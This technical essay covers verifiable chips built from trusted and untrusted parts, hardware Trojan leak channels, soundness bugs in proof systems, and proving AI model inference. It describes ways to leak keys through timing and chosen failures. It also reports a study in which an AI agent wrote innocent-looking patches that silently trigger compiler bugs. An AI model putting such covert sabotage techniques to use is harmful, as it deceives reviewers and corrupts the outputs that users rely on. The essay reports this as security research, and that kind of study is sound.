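With thousands of copies, the preparation adds little to the total, and the advantage approaches 0.57/0.11, or about five. This fits the overall gain of three to five times that Wahby and colleagues report. Giraffe can do better than Zebra on the same kind of circuit because its verifier does two multiplications per gate of width, compared with six for Zebra's. Deeper circuits save more because each added layer increases the baseline's work but barely increases the verifier's.

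If the 327,680 gates of the earlier example form 64 copies of the smaller circuit, Giraffe's verifier should need roughly 21 to 25 millijoules. Zebra's needs about 22, excluding preparation. A buyer with that kind of workload would save little energy by choosing Giraffe, but would not need the deliveries that Zebra requires.

On Curve25519, Giraffe breaks even at about 30 copies that each process 20 points, or 600 points in total, compared with 100 for Zebra. On the image search described earlier, it breaks even at about 30 parallel searches, and after that uses about a fifth of the baseline's energy. On a loop that the compiler had cut into parallel chunks, Giraffe's advantage over the baseline roughly tripled as the loop grew from 2,048 to 16,384 iterations.

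Thirty copies is very few by the standards of the time. Even ignoring the prover's work, the SNARK system Pinocchio needed more than 6,000 instances of matrix multiplication to save work, and another system needed more than 90,000. Saving work on a single instance was even harder. The fastest SNARK implementation took at least 6 milliseconds to check a proof, long enough for a processor to do 16 million operations, and it could handle circuits of only 10 to 16 million gates. These figures are about a decade old, and SNARKs have improved greatly since.

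### Chip area is less favourable

A larger computation improves Zebra's energy result but can make its area result worse, because the verifier's chip stays about the same size while the prover's grows. The NTT table shows this. For 1,024 points and s = 10, the weighted area is 61 + 24/10, or about 63 mm². The system finishes 50,000 runs a second, so it needs 1.3 mm² for every thousand runs per second. The same calculation for other cases gives:

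| s | 1,024 points | 8,192 points | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 mm² | 9.7 mm² | 8 times |
| 3 | 1.4 mm² | 16 mm² | 12 times |
| 1 | 1.7 mm² | 33 mm² | 20 times |
| 1/3 | 2.6 mm² | 86 mm² | 33 times |

The larger transform has about ten times as many butterflies, so the baseline's area per unit of throughput should also grow about tenfold. Zebra improves relative to the baseline only if advanced chip area is much cheaper than trusted area. If both kinds of area cost the same, the larger transform is a worse choice on this measure, even though it saves more energy.

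Wahby and colleagues give a second reason why Zebra does worse on area than on energy in both applications. Only about 30% of the native operations are multiplications, and the baseline chip needs few resources for the rest.

Giraffe has the same weakness. Its prover needs more area as the circuit gets wider and more storage as the number of copies grows. Its designers warn that it may cost more to manufacture than the baseline at a given speed, even where it uses less energy. They judge it less competitive on area than on energy, and the break-even point of 30 copies counts only energy.

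A principal therefore has to estimate s before relying on either system. Commercial prices suggest a low value, since leading factories charge a lot per square millimetre. But a small trusted factory with few customers may also be expensive, which would raise s.

### Masks, design work and the price of distrust

Neither measure includes one-off costs. Zebra can reuse its verifier design, while the baseline needs a new trusted design for each computation. But Zebra also needs multimillion-dollar masks for the prover. Wahby and colleagues said they didn't know which option would be cheaper.

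Electricity savings alone are unlikely to pay for the masks. Suppose a Zebra system runs the 20-layer circuit at the full 150 watts. A baseline at the same speed would draw about 246 watts, so Zebra would save 96 watts, or about 840 kilowatt-hours a year. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $84 a year. If the masks cost $3 million and serve 1,000 systems, each system must save $3,000, which would take 36 years. With a fivefold advantage, as in Giraffe's best cases, it would take about six years.

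There could be better reasons to build one than saving electricity. A trusted chip limited to 150 watts would complete only about 60% as many runs as Zebra, or a fifth as many as Giraffe at its best. The extra speed may matter more to a buyer who needs it in a confined space, such as a vehicle. The principal would also no longer need to design that trusted chip, which could save more than the masks cost.

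Both systems still use far more energy than an untrusted chip that produces no proofs. The arithmetic in the 20-layer circuit takes about 35 microjoules on a 45 nm chip and less than one on a 7 nm chip. Zebra uses 22.4 millijoules, more than 20,000 times the 7 nm figure. Most of that energy goes into the old verifier, so a more efficient prover would hardly reduce it.

### What a better trusted factory changes

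All the favourable results depend on the principal's best trusted factory being limited to about 350 nm. If the principal can trust a 45 nm factory instead, the baseline uses about 35 microjoules for the arithmetic in the 20-layer circuit and Zebra's verifier uses about 21, which leaves 14 for the prover to break even. Even under the cube rule, a 7 nm prover uses about 59 microjoules, so the system uses more than twice as much energy as the baseline. If both chips are made at 45 nm, it uses more than 400 times as much.

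With a 7 nm prover, this circuit probably breaks even at a trusted node between 60 and 110 nm. That is a rough estimate from scaling rules, but it agrees with the designers' finding that the gap between the two nodes must be more than a decade.

Communication also becomes a problem. Sending a number to the other chip takes about 1/200 of the energy of a multiplication at 350 nm, but nearly three times the energy of one at 45 nm. For large batches, Giraffe's prover does only about ten times the work of the computation, so on arithmetic alone Giraffe could tolerate a smaller gap than Zebra. But communication between the chips would offset much of that advantage, and Giraffe's designers still list a large gap among its requirements.

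A verifier made at a more advanced process node finishes its work sooner, so the prover needs more area to keep up. A prover made at a less advanced node is both larger and slower.

A prover made at a newer node than 7 nm would use less energy, but with a 350 nm verifier this would barely reduce the total, because the prover already accounts for only about 1% of it. A newer prover helps mainly when the trusted node is close to the break-even point.

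The premise that few countries can make advanced chips therefore matters less than it seems. In 2016 Wahby and colleagues counted 13 top-end foundries in five countries. That count is out of date, and TSMC has since started making 4 nm chips in Arizona. A domestic factory isn't automatically trustworthy, because the principal must also trust the company that runs it. The US Department of Defense, for example, uses designated trusted foundries to control its supply chain.

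But even a trusted factory at 45 nm, a generation that was new in the late 2000s, is enough to make Zebra pointless. Zebra can save energy only for principals whose best trusted factory is considerably older than that, like India with its 800 nm technology in the 2016 example. To apply these results today, a principal would start from the best node it can trust and repeat the calculation with current figures for both factories.

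## What an accepted proof guarantees and what it does not

An accepted proof supports only the claim that this output is what the agreed circuit computes for this input. If the output is wrong, a verifier like Zebra's accepts it with probability less than ε, the soundness error worked out earlier. For the circuit with 20 layers of 16,384 gates, ε is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The bound holds no matter how someone altered the prover chip, even if they replaced it with a counterfeit.

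The bound limits how often the verifier accepts a wrong output, not the probability that an accepted output is wrong. If a chip returns only wrong outputs, every output the verifier accepts from it is wrong, but the verifier would accept one only about once in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ runs. Over the life of a system, the chance that the verifier accepts any wrong output is at most ε times the number of runs.

The bound applies only if the verifier works as designed and the prover cannot predict the challenges. The claim is also relative to the input the verifier received and the circuit its wiring values describe, both of which the verifier takes as given. If either is wrong, the verifier will accept a correct result for a computation other than the intended one.

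An accepted proof doesn't identify the chip. A counterfeit that computes correctly will pass every check, and so will a chip with a Trojan that hasn't yet activated.

### Attack by attack

| Attack | Effect of the proof | What else the builder needs |
|---|---|---|
| A Trojan returns a wrong output on a secret trigger | Stops it | A verifier that holds back each output until it accepts |
| Someone swaps the prover for a counterfeit | Stops wrong outputs but doesn't reveal the swap | Identity checks, if the swap itself matters |
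| The prover refuses to answer | Reveals it | A time limit and a fallback |
| The prover leaks inputs by radio, power use or timing | Does nothing | Shielding, a filtered power supply, fixed release times |
| The prover hides data in deliberate failures | Reveals the failures but not the data | A limit on failures, and a way to hide them from outsiders |
| The prover damages the verifier through shared power or wiring | Does nothing | Separate supplies, current limits, electrical isolation |
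| An attacker tampers with the verifier or its key | Does nothing | Trusted delivery and physical protection |
| An attacker alters the verifier's stored data | Does nothing, but the encryption reveals it | Numbered records, so that nobody can replay old ones |
| Someone feeds the system false inputs | Does nothing | Trusted sensors or signed inputs |

The verifier will catch a prover that uses a different input from the one it received, because the verifier finishes by evaluating the extension of its own copy of the input. But the verifier can't recognise a false reading from a broken or rigged sensor, and will accept a result computed correctly from one.

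If the verifier only sends a yes-or-no signal to another part that releases the output, an attacker can bypass the check by forcing that one wire, without forging a proof. In the arrangement Wahby and colleagues describe, the operator receives the output from the verifier itself, which removes this weak point.

### Leaks that accompany correct outputs

Zebra's prover receives every input unencrypted. If an input is secret, a Trojan can transmit it by radio or encode it in the chip's power use while the chip still returns correct outputs with valid proofs.

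Timing is an especially easy channel for leaking secrets. In each run, a Trojan can answer either promptly or slightly late, depending on one bit of a secret key, and the verifier still accepts the run. An outsider who can time the outputs learns one bit per run, so at 10,000 runs a second they learn a 256-bit key in about 26 milliseconds. Releasing each output at a fixed delay after its input closes this channel, as long as that delay is longer than the slowest honest run.

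Designers can look for some leaks before manufacture. *ZK-Audit* (Rieyan and Tsoutsos, 2026) estimates how much a design's switching activity depends on its inputs, since switching draws power. In the paper's test, one component of the standard encryption method AES exceeded the chosen limit in 86 of 100 trials. But the method examines the design and leaves out physical effects, so it can't detect a leak that the foundry adds later.

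A Trojan can hide almost no data in the proof messages, at least in Zebra's protocol, because the circuit, the input and the verifier's challenges determine every number the prover should send. Sending any other number turns a true claim into a false one, which the verifier almost certainly rejects.

Circuits with hints, however, can let a Trojan hide data in an accepted proof. In the zero test described earlier, the prover supplies a number m, and any m passes when x is zero. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, a Trojan could store 61 bits of a secret in each such m. The secret could leak if the proofs leave the device, for example because a regulator collects them.

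### Messages hidden in failures

A rejected run is visible to the operator and often to outsiders, so a Trojan can use rejections to leak information. For example, a server might multiply points sent by its clients by a secret 255-bit number v. A Trojan in its prover could read the last eight bits of a client's point as a position i, and return a wrong result if bit i of v is 1. A malicious client could then learn all of v by sending 255 requests and noting which ones failed.

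Someone would probably notice that many failures. But a Trojan could cause only one failure in every million runs and encode about 20 bits in which run fails. Thirteen failures would then be enough to leak a 256-bit key. At 10,000 runs a second, that would take about 22 minutes, and the failures could pass for hardware faults.

The fallback described earlier, a trusted processor that recomputes rejected results, hides the message from outsiders if the system also releases all outputs after the same delay. Anyone who can read the operator's failure logs would still receive the message.

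### Isolation is an assumption

Zebra's design assumes isolation, and Wahby and colleagues also assume that the prover has no access to the verifier's private state. They acknowledge that eliminating hidden channels is a separate research topic.

They suggest separate power supplies and shielding, but they also stack the two chips in one package to save energy on communication. This puts the untrusted chip very close to the trusted one, which makes heat and electromagnetic interference harder to block. A builder who worries more about leaks than about energy might reasonably put the chips further apart and accept a slower link.

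A separate supply also lets designers limit the prover's current. In the design for the 1,024-point NTT, the prover uses 16 microjoules every 20 microseconds, or 0.8 watts. A limit slightly above that would stop a Trojan from overheating the stack, but the Trojan could still signal through small changes in power use.

Even perfect isolation between the chips leaves the failure signals, because the verifier itself passes on the news of a rejection.

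### A formal definition of secrecy

In *Secure Outsourcing of Cryptographic Circuits Manufacturing* (2018), Ateniese, Kiayias and colleagues consider this the main drawback of Zebra's approach. Zebra ensures that each output is either correct or invalid, but whether and how an output is invalid can depend on the circuit's secrets. A verifier that reveals only that it rejected a run leaks about one bit at a time, which was enough in the server example. They first circulated their work in May 2016 as *Secure Outsourcing of Circuit Manufacturing*.

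Their definition starts from an original circuit with a secret memory. A "compiler", meaning a design procedure, turns it into a new circuit made of several components, and decides which ones outside foundries will make. The definition then compares two situations:

1. In the real one, the dishonest foundries change their components in any way they like. The designer assembles the device and loads the secret. An attacker who knows about the changes feeds the device inputs and observes its outputs.
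2. In the ideal one, a program called a simulator has to imitate what the attacker sees. It can use the original, unaltered circuit, but only by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs. It may also receive ℓ bits of information about the secret.

The compiler is (ℓ, t)-secure if no efficient test can tell the two situations apart for any set of up to t dishonest foundries. With ℓ = 0, an attacker learns nothing from the altered device that a clean one wouldn't reveal. The components that the designer makes in-house must also be smaller in total than the original circuit, since otherwise the designer could build that circuit in-house instead.

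The definition covers secrecy but does not guarantee correct outputs or availability. A device that always returns an error, or always returns the same wrong number, satisfies the definition because a simulator can easily imitate it, so it reveals nothing. With a single foundry, the correctness of accepted outputs comes from the soundness of the proof system.

#### One foundry

Ateniese and colleagues give two compilers for a single dishonest foundry. The one that achieves ℓ = 0 hides the data from the prover:

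1. A trusted component encodes the input, the secret memory and any random bits in encrypted form.
2. The outsourced component computes on the encrypted data and returns an encrypted result with a proof.
3. A trusted component checks the proof. It decrypts the result if the proof is valid and otherwise returns an error.

The device also needs a trusted random number generator. The device's memory can come from an untrusted foundry if the device encrypts and authenticates the data stored there.

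In the server example, the Trojan couldn't read v or the position the client sent, so it couldn't make its failures depend on a chosen bit of v. The security proof uses the same idea. Its simulator runs the altered device with a memory of zeros and returns an error whenever the device does. Otherwise, it returns the original circuit's output. If an attacker could detect the switch to zeros, the encryption would have failed to hide the memory.

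This requires a proof system that hides its inputs and stays secure when an attacker can see which proofs the verifier accepts. Ateniese and colleagues knew of suitable systems only from a 2014 paper by Fiore, Gennaro and Pastro. These systems use fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any computation on encrypted data. They also rely on a "knowledge of exponent" assumption, that anyone who can produce certain pairs of numbers must know the exponent that links them.

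#### Several foundries

With several foundries, the trusted part of the device can split each input into shares and give one to each foundry's chip. The chips compute on the shares together through secure multiparty computation, and a trusted part combines their results. The secret is safe if at least one foundry is honest, as in Myst, the board of smart-card chips described earlier. Ateniese and colleagues' compiler for this design accepts any circuit, whereas Myst handles a few cryptographic operations. Their other compiler for several foundries uses proof systems with multiple provers.

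The table shows how each part grows, without constant factors. The original circuit has s gates, n inputs and v outputs. The number of foundries is m, and λ is a security parameter.

| Compiler | Dishonest foundries it tolerates | Trusted part | Outsourced part | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One foundry, encrypted data | The only one | n + v | s · log s | Fully homomorphic encryption, knowledge of exponent |
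| Several foundries, SPDZ protocol | m − 1 | multiplications × m | s · m + m³ | A more limited form of homomorphic encryption |
| Several foundries, a 2017 protocol by Wang and colleagues | m − 1 | multiplications × m² | s · m² · λ / log s | Oblivious transfer |

Oblivious transfer lets a receiver obtain one of two messages without the sender learning which.

The design in the single-foundry row probably has very large constant factors, although it looks the most attractive. Computing on encrypted data takes far more work than computing on plain data, and the old trusted chip would have to encrypt every input and decrypt every output. Since Zebra's verifier already uses about 99% of the system's energy, this extra work would probably rule out any saving over the native baseline.

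The methods that use several foundries have a different weakness. If half of a circuit's gates are multiplications and the designer uses three foundries, the SPDZ formula, taken literally, gives 1.5 trusted operations per gate in the original circuit. The trusted part would then be no smaller than the circuit it replaces. The method therefore seems to suit circuits with few multiplications, on which Zebra performs worst.

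Ateniese and colleagues also mention an older protocol whose trusted preparation doesn't grow with the computation. It needs a majority of honest foundries, but it guarantees an output even if the others refuse to take part, which none of the single-foundry designs can do.

They also discuss an approach by Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert that relies on testing. The designer splits the circuit into parts, orders several copies of each part, and tests the device a secret number of times before use. With t tests, q later uses and ℓ copies (not the ℓ bits above), the device is secure with probability at least 1 − (q/t)^(ℓ/2). For 10 million tests, a million uses and ten copies, that is at least 99.999%. But the designer must know the maximum number of uses in advance and test the device more times than that, which is unrealistic for a busy server.

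Ateniese and colleagues' definition covers only attacks through the device's inputs and outputs, and explicitly excludes hidden antennas. Encrypting the data would make an antenna on the prover fairly harmless, because the prover would have nothing readable to send. The trusted components still handle unencrypted data, so they need shielding from the prover. Ateniese and colleagues show that this kind of secrecy is possible, but they don't estimate the energy or chip area it requires.

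### Correct proofs of the wrong computation

A proof can be valid even when the circuit contains a mistake. Suppose a principal wants a chip that adds 32-bit numbers the way a processor does, where 4,294,967,295 + 1 wraps around to 0. If the designer writes a plain field addition, the chip returns 4,294,967,296. The verifier accepts the proof of this result every time, because the result is the correct output of the circuit as written.

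A compiler can introduce such mistakes even when the program is right. Zebra's tools generate both the prover's hardware and the verifier's wiring values from one description of the circuit. If these tools make a mistake only in the hardware, the prover no longer matches the wiring values and the verifier rejects its outputs. But if an earlier compiler made the mistake when it turned the program into that description, the prover and verifier both use the wrong circuit and the proofs pass.

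zkVMs, which prove the work of a general processor, depend on ordinary compilers in the same way. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, collected 88 known bugs that make the compiler for the language Rust produce wrong code. They built a small test program for each bug and ran it in two zkVMs. In SP1, 48 of the bugs led to a wrong output, and in Jolt 46 did. Either zkVM would have proved the wrong output as readily as the right one.

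These bugs seldom affect existing programs by accident. Tan and colleagues compiled 13 real programs with faulty and repaired versions of the compiler, which gave 552 pairs of compiled programs. The two programs were identical in 447 pairs, and the researchers found no input that produced different results in the other 105.

Deliberate attempts to exploit compiler bugs were more successful. Researchers asked an AI agent to write small patches that look like ordinary improvements and keep the source code correct, but trigger a known compiler bug. The agent succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, at a median cost of about $40 per project. In one patched program, which edits signed photos, a user who asks for the strongest darkening, −128, gets the photo back unchanged, along with a valid proof that the edit was done. A reviewer could prove the patched source code correct, because the error exists only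 in the compiled code.

Four of the agent's 12 successful patches produced wrong outputs, and the other eight made the program fail on a valid input. These numbers understate the threat in one respect, because they cover only public bugs and an attacker might know of others.

### Circuits with missing constraints

When a circuit uses hints from the prover, its equations have to rule out every false hint. Wen and colleagues describe a case from the zkVM OpenVM. RISC-V instructions can contain a 12-bit number, and OpenVM splits it into two smaller numbers, a and b, with

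a + 256 × b = the 12-bit number.

In 12 bits, −1 is encoded as 4,095, so a, the low eight bits, should be 255 and b, the high four bits, should be 15. OpenVM checked that b fit in eight bits but not that it was below 16, so a dishonest prover could choose b = 31, which gives 8,191, and prove an addition with the wrong number.

Ordinary tests don't find such mistakes, because an honest prover always supplies the right hints. A tester has to alter the hints and check whether the equations still hold. Wen and colleagues used 37 known zkVM bugs as a benchmark, and 28 were of this type. The other nine made the zkVM crash or compute something different from what the instruction set requires. Their tool found 25 of the 37, while an earlier tool found five.

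Zebra's two applications avoid the problem of missing constraints because their circuits have no hints. The inputs determine every gate, so the prover cannot choose any gate's value.

### Soundness bugs in 2025 and 2026

Most of the known bugs come from blockchain systems, where a forged proof can create or release money. The bugs occurred in nearly every part of the software.

The most serious missing constraint was in Orchard, the part of the cryptocurrency Zcash that hides payments. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) report in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that Orchard's circuit for elliptic-curve multiplication accepted false inputs from May 2022 until an emergency fix in early June 2026. Many expert cryptographers had missed the error. Hornby found it with the help of an AI model, Opus 4.8, and exploited the error to create unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network.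 Wilcox and colleagues think earlier attacks are unlikely, but nobody can use cryptography to find out because the payments are hidden.

zkVMs had similar problems. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, tested six and found 11 bugs in three of them. One was in RISC Zero, which had already been through audits, and it earned a $50,000 reward. A zkVM's libraries can be at fault too. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe an error in an OpenVM library that let a prover forge the result of a common cryptographic check. Their AI auditor found it, and only programs that used the library were at risk.

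Other bugs were in the verifier. According to OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk’s PLONK* (2026), the Dusk blockchain's verifier used four values from the prover without validating them. This let an attacker prove any false statement and create coins from nothing.

Several systems had the Fiat–Shamir flaw described earlier, in which data are left out of the hash that produces the challenges. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) covers six: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. The missing data were part of the claim or values from the prover, so an attacker could solve a few equations to find false data that the verifier would accept. Ceno and Expander use GKR, the protocol behind Zebra. In Expander, the missing data were the public input. The developers fixed all six systems between October 2025 and March 2026, usually with one or two lines of code.

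OtterSec blames this partly on research papers, which tend to describe the interactive protocol and leave the hashing to programmers. In software with several layers, each team may also assume that another layer includes the value.

Thieves have exploited related errors. In June 2026 attackers took about $2 million in each of two thefts from abandoned products of the company Aztec. BlockSec, a security firm quoted in The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product*, traced both thefts to circuits that didn't properly tie their public inputs to the proof. In September the payments company Payy lost $1.8 million, according to White's *Payy Network bridge fully drained of $1.8 million*. Tan and colleagues put the loss at about $1.9 million and write that Payy's own circuit was correct and that the bug was in the proof system underneath it.

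Some proof systems also need a setup phase. zkSecurity explains that the widely used Groth16 relies on parameters derived from secret random numbers, and that anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* reports that at FoomCash, two parameters that should have been independent were identical from the first day, so the proof check failed completely.

Finally, the cryptography can weaken. In December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254, an elliptic curve used in many such proofs, "should now be treated as insecure". According to White's *Assume it's cooked*, they didn't explain the weakness or estimate the cost of an attack. Abrams reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (2026) that the Foundation considers the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets safe. The payment-hiding service Tornado Cash, which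 held about $491 million, can't replace the curve because nobody can change its contracts.

Zebra's design avoids many of these problems. Its verifier sends the challenges during the run, its circuits have no hints, and it doesn't use an elliptic curve to check proofs. But like Groth16, it depends on secrets that someone prepares in advance. Anyone who kept a copy of the integrator's records would know the challenges and could help a prover forge proofs. The verifier could also skip a check, as Dusk's did, or receive wrong wiring values. A mistake in a verifier chip would be much harder to fix than one in software. Rewards attract researchers to look for mistakes in blockchain software, but only a few people might check a verifier made for one buyer.

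### Questions for an assessor

- Who compared the circuit with the specification? The comparison should include extreme inputs and a reference program that someone else wrote.
- Which compilers produced the circuit, and does anyone track the known bugs in those versions?
- Does the circuit use hints? If so, has anyone proved that the equations allow only one output for each input?
- What is the soundness error for this circuit and field, and how many runs, including retries, will the system make in its lifetime?
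- Where do the challenges come from, and could the prover or its foundry learn them early?
- If the system uses hashes instead of live challenges, do they cover the circuit, the input, the output and every earlier message?
- Which cryptographic assumptions does the system need, and how would the operator replace a broken component? If there was a setup phase, who could have kept its secrets?
- Who made and delivered the verifier, and who calculated its wiring values?
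- Does the verifier hold back every output until it accepts? What happens after a rejection or a timeout?
- Which wires, power supplies and other components can the prover reach? Ask for measurements, since a diagram won't show interference.
- Does the prover see secrets in plain form? If it does, how does the builder prevent leaks by radio, power use, timing and failures?
- Who supplies the inputs, and how does the verifier know that nobody has changed them?
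- Has anyone tested the verifier against a prover designed to cheat? Tests with an honest prover would have missed most of the bugs above.
- If someone finds a mistake in the verifier after delivery, can the operator fix it without a new chip?

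## Proving AI computations

AI chips are natural candidates for provers because most of their work is matrix multiplication, which the sum-check protocol can prove with very little extra computation. But proving a large AI model's computations is still difficult because the model rounds its numbers, uses many functions other than addition and multiplication, and produces enormous amounts of intermediate data.

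A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights learned in training, then applies a simple activation function to each result. If a chip processes a batch of inputs together, their lists form a second matrix, and the layer's main computation is multiplying the two matrices.

### A shortcut for matrix products

Zebra would prove a matrix product gate by gate. Justin Thaler, who also refined GKR, found a way to prove the whole product with a single sum-check. If W holds the weights, Y the inputs and Z their product, then

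Z̃(q, r) = Σⱼ W̃(q, j) × Ỹ(j, r),

where q and r are random points in place of a row label and a column label, and j runs over the columns of W.

The matrices from the Freivalds' check example show how this works. Modulo 7, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (0, 1), and their product has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1). For q = 2 and r = 3, the extension of the product is 10 − 3 − 4 + 6 = 9, which is 2 modulo 7. Mixing the rows of A with the weights 1 − q and q gives (5, 6). Mixing the columns of B with the weights 1 − r and r gives (8, 3), which is (1, 3) modulo 7. Multiplying the matching entries of these two results and adding gives 5 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 23, which is also 2 modulo 7.

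Multiplying a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix by a batch of 1,024 inputs takes about a billion field multiplications. The sum has 1,024 terms, so the proof takes ten rounds. The prover's main extra work is mixing the rows of one matrix and the columns of the other, which takes about 2 million multiplications, or 0.2% of the original work. By comparison, Zebra's prover performed about 450 multiplications for each one in the 20-layer circuit.

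### SafetyNets

Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017), in *SafetyNets*, used this shortcut to prove the output of whole neural networks. Garg had also worked on Zebra, but here the untrusted party was a cloud server that might run a cheaper model or alter its results. The client and the server both know the weights, and they work backwards through the network:

1. The server returns the numbers that enter the last activation, and the client applies that activation itself.
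2. The client evaluates the extension of these numbers at a random point. Thaler's sum-check turns this into a claim about the layer's weights and a claim about its inputs.
3. The client checks the first claim against its own copy of the weights.
4. A second sum-check takes the other claim back through the previous layer's activation, and the procedure repeats.
5. The last claim is about the original input, which the client has.

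The network must consist of additions and multiplications of integers. Most networks used activations such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and therefore needs a comparison. SafetyNets squares each number instead, and adds up neighbouring values where other image networks would pick the largest. Developers can train the network with ordinary decimal numbers, but must then scale and round the weights. Squaring makes numbers grow quickly, and they must stay within the field. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the number 1,000 becomes too large after three squarings.

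Ghodsi and colleagues tested networks with three and four layers, which recognised 99.4% of handwritten digits in one standard test and reached 75.22% accuracy in a speech test. The proofs added less than 5% to the server's running time and required less than 8 kilobytes of messages. The client spent between an eightieth and an eighth of the time it would have needed to run the network itself. The soundness error was below 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion.

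The client saves more work with a larger batch. To check the claim about a layer's weights, it has to process every weight, which takes about as many multiplications as running the layer on one input, so it would save almost nothing with a batch of one. In a verifiable ASIC with a fixed network, an integrator could compute these weight evaluations in advance, as it does for the wiring values in Zebra.

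### Why large language models are harder

SafetyNets avoided most of the difficulties by choosing networks that suited the proof. The developer of a large language model, however, usually wants to prove the computations of the model that customers already use, and to keep its weights secret. Xia, Xu and Wang examined why such proofs take so much work in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

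AI chips multiply 8- and 16-bit numbers, many of them in floating point, which keeps only a few significant digits and rounds the rest. Proof systems instead do exact arithmetic on elements of a finite field, which are 31 to 256 bits long. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Most provers therefore convert the model to integers and run it again over the field, so the calculation they prove differs slightly from the one that produced the customer's answer.

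Language models also use functions such as exponentials and square roots, which provers handle with look-up tables. Because the verifier can't see the weights, the prover has to commit to them and later prove that it used the committed values.

The intermediate data can be far larger than the model. Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model to new data. To prove one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, a prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The proof fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover works through the layers one at a time.

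### Proof times in late 2026

zkLLM, a well-known prover, takes 803 seconds on a GPU to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens (words and word fragments) in one pass. At its maximum speed, the same GPU could do the multiplications in that pass in about 0.17 seconds, so proving probably takes a few thousand times as long as running the model.

Fine-tuning is no easier to prove. VeriLoRA is a prover for a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the main model fixed. It takes 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, which its developers estimate is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model and calculated slowdowns of 5,000 to 11,100 times. The higher figure seems wrong, because it implies that a step on 2,048 tokens takes 23 milliseconds without a proof, while the forward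 pass alone should take the GPU at least 90 milliseconds.

Checking the proof of that step took another 40 seconds, much longer than running the step. A verifier with access to the weights and data could check the step faster by rerunning it, so this proof is useful only when the developer wants to keep the weights or data secret.

Two recent systems report much higher speeds:

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
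|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 2.6 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | Processor-based server | 1.4 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 53 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 GPU | 110 |

Attestable, a company that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, reported proving 53 tokens per second for a single sequence of 16,000 tokens, or about five minutes for the whole sequence. The proofs are 4 to 8 megabytes, and a processor checks them in under a second. The system rounds the inputs of matrix products to integers but proves the other functions in floating point.

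Attestable claims that its proofs have 100 bits of security, meaning that a forgery should take about 2¹⁰⁰ operations, but as of 12 August 2026 outsiders couldn't check whether the proofs were sound. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company hadn't named its proof system or published the finite field it uses, a soundness analysis, or anything that would let others repeat its tests. Published proof systems have had many soundness bugs, which is a good reason to wait for these details.

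In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a prover developed with researchers from several universities and companies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says the aim is for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. This would expose a reseller that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a rate of 110 tokens per second for a model with 400 billion parameters. The model uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, so the task is smaller than the model's size suggests. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls the system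 "intermediate progress". Unlike Attestable, Anthropic has published a technical report and the code, so others can look for mistakes.

An overhead below 100 could make a verifiable ASIC worth building. By the earlier estimate, a 45 nm chip uses 50 to 100 times as much energy as a 7 nm chip for the same work. If FlashProve's overhead applied to energy as well as time, a 7 nm chip could run and prove a model with roughly the energy that a trusted 45 nm chip needs just to run it. Zebra could not break even against a 45 nm baseline. The energy comparison is very rough because large models also use a lot of energy to move data to and from memory, and newer factories reduce that energy less than they reduce the energy used for computation.

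A sound proof does not establish the quality of the committed model. Xia and colleagues mention an attack in which a provider keeps the advertised architecture and number of parameters but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. For instance, many language models add each layer's result to its input, so a layer whose weights are all zero passes its input on unchanged. The proof is still valid because the provider did run the model it committed to. A customer therefore also needs evidence that the committed model is the one that someone evaluated.

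### What new hardware could contribute

Chip designers have paid little attention to proving AI computations. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 accelerators for proofs, including GPU software and custom chips such as zkSpeed and zkPHIRE. Only three had been tested on a machine-learning model or circuit, all of them on image networks much smaller than a modern language model. Nine of the 20 mainly accelerate number-theoretic transforms or sums of elliptic-curve points, but provers for large models rely on sum-check and look-ups. Xia and colleagues found no accelerator built around look-ups for activations.

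Speeding up one operation may not help much, because the largest part of the work differs between provers and changes with the length of the text. In zkLLM's proofs, recomputing the model over the field took 32% of the time for 1,024 tokens and 44% for 2,048. A chip that made this step instantaneous would make the longer proof only 1.8 times faster. One GPU system made sum-check about eight times faster, but complete proofs only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster.

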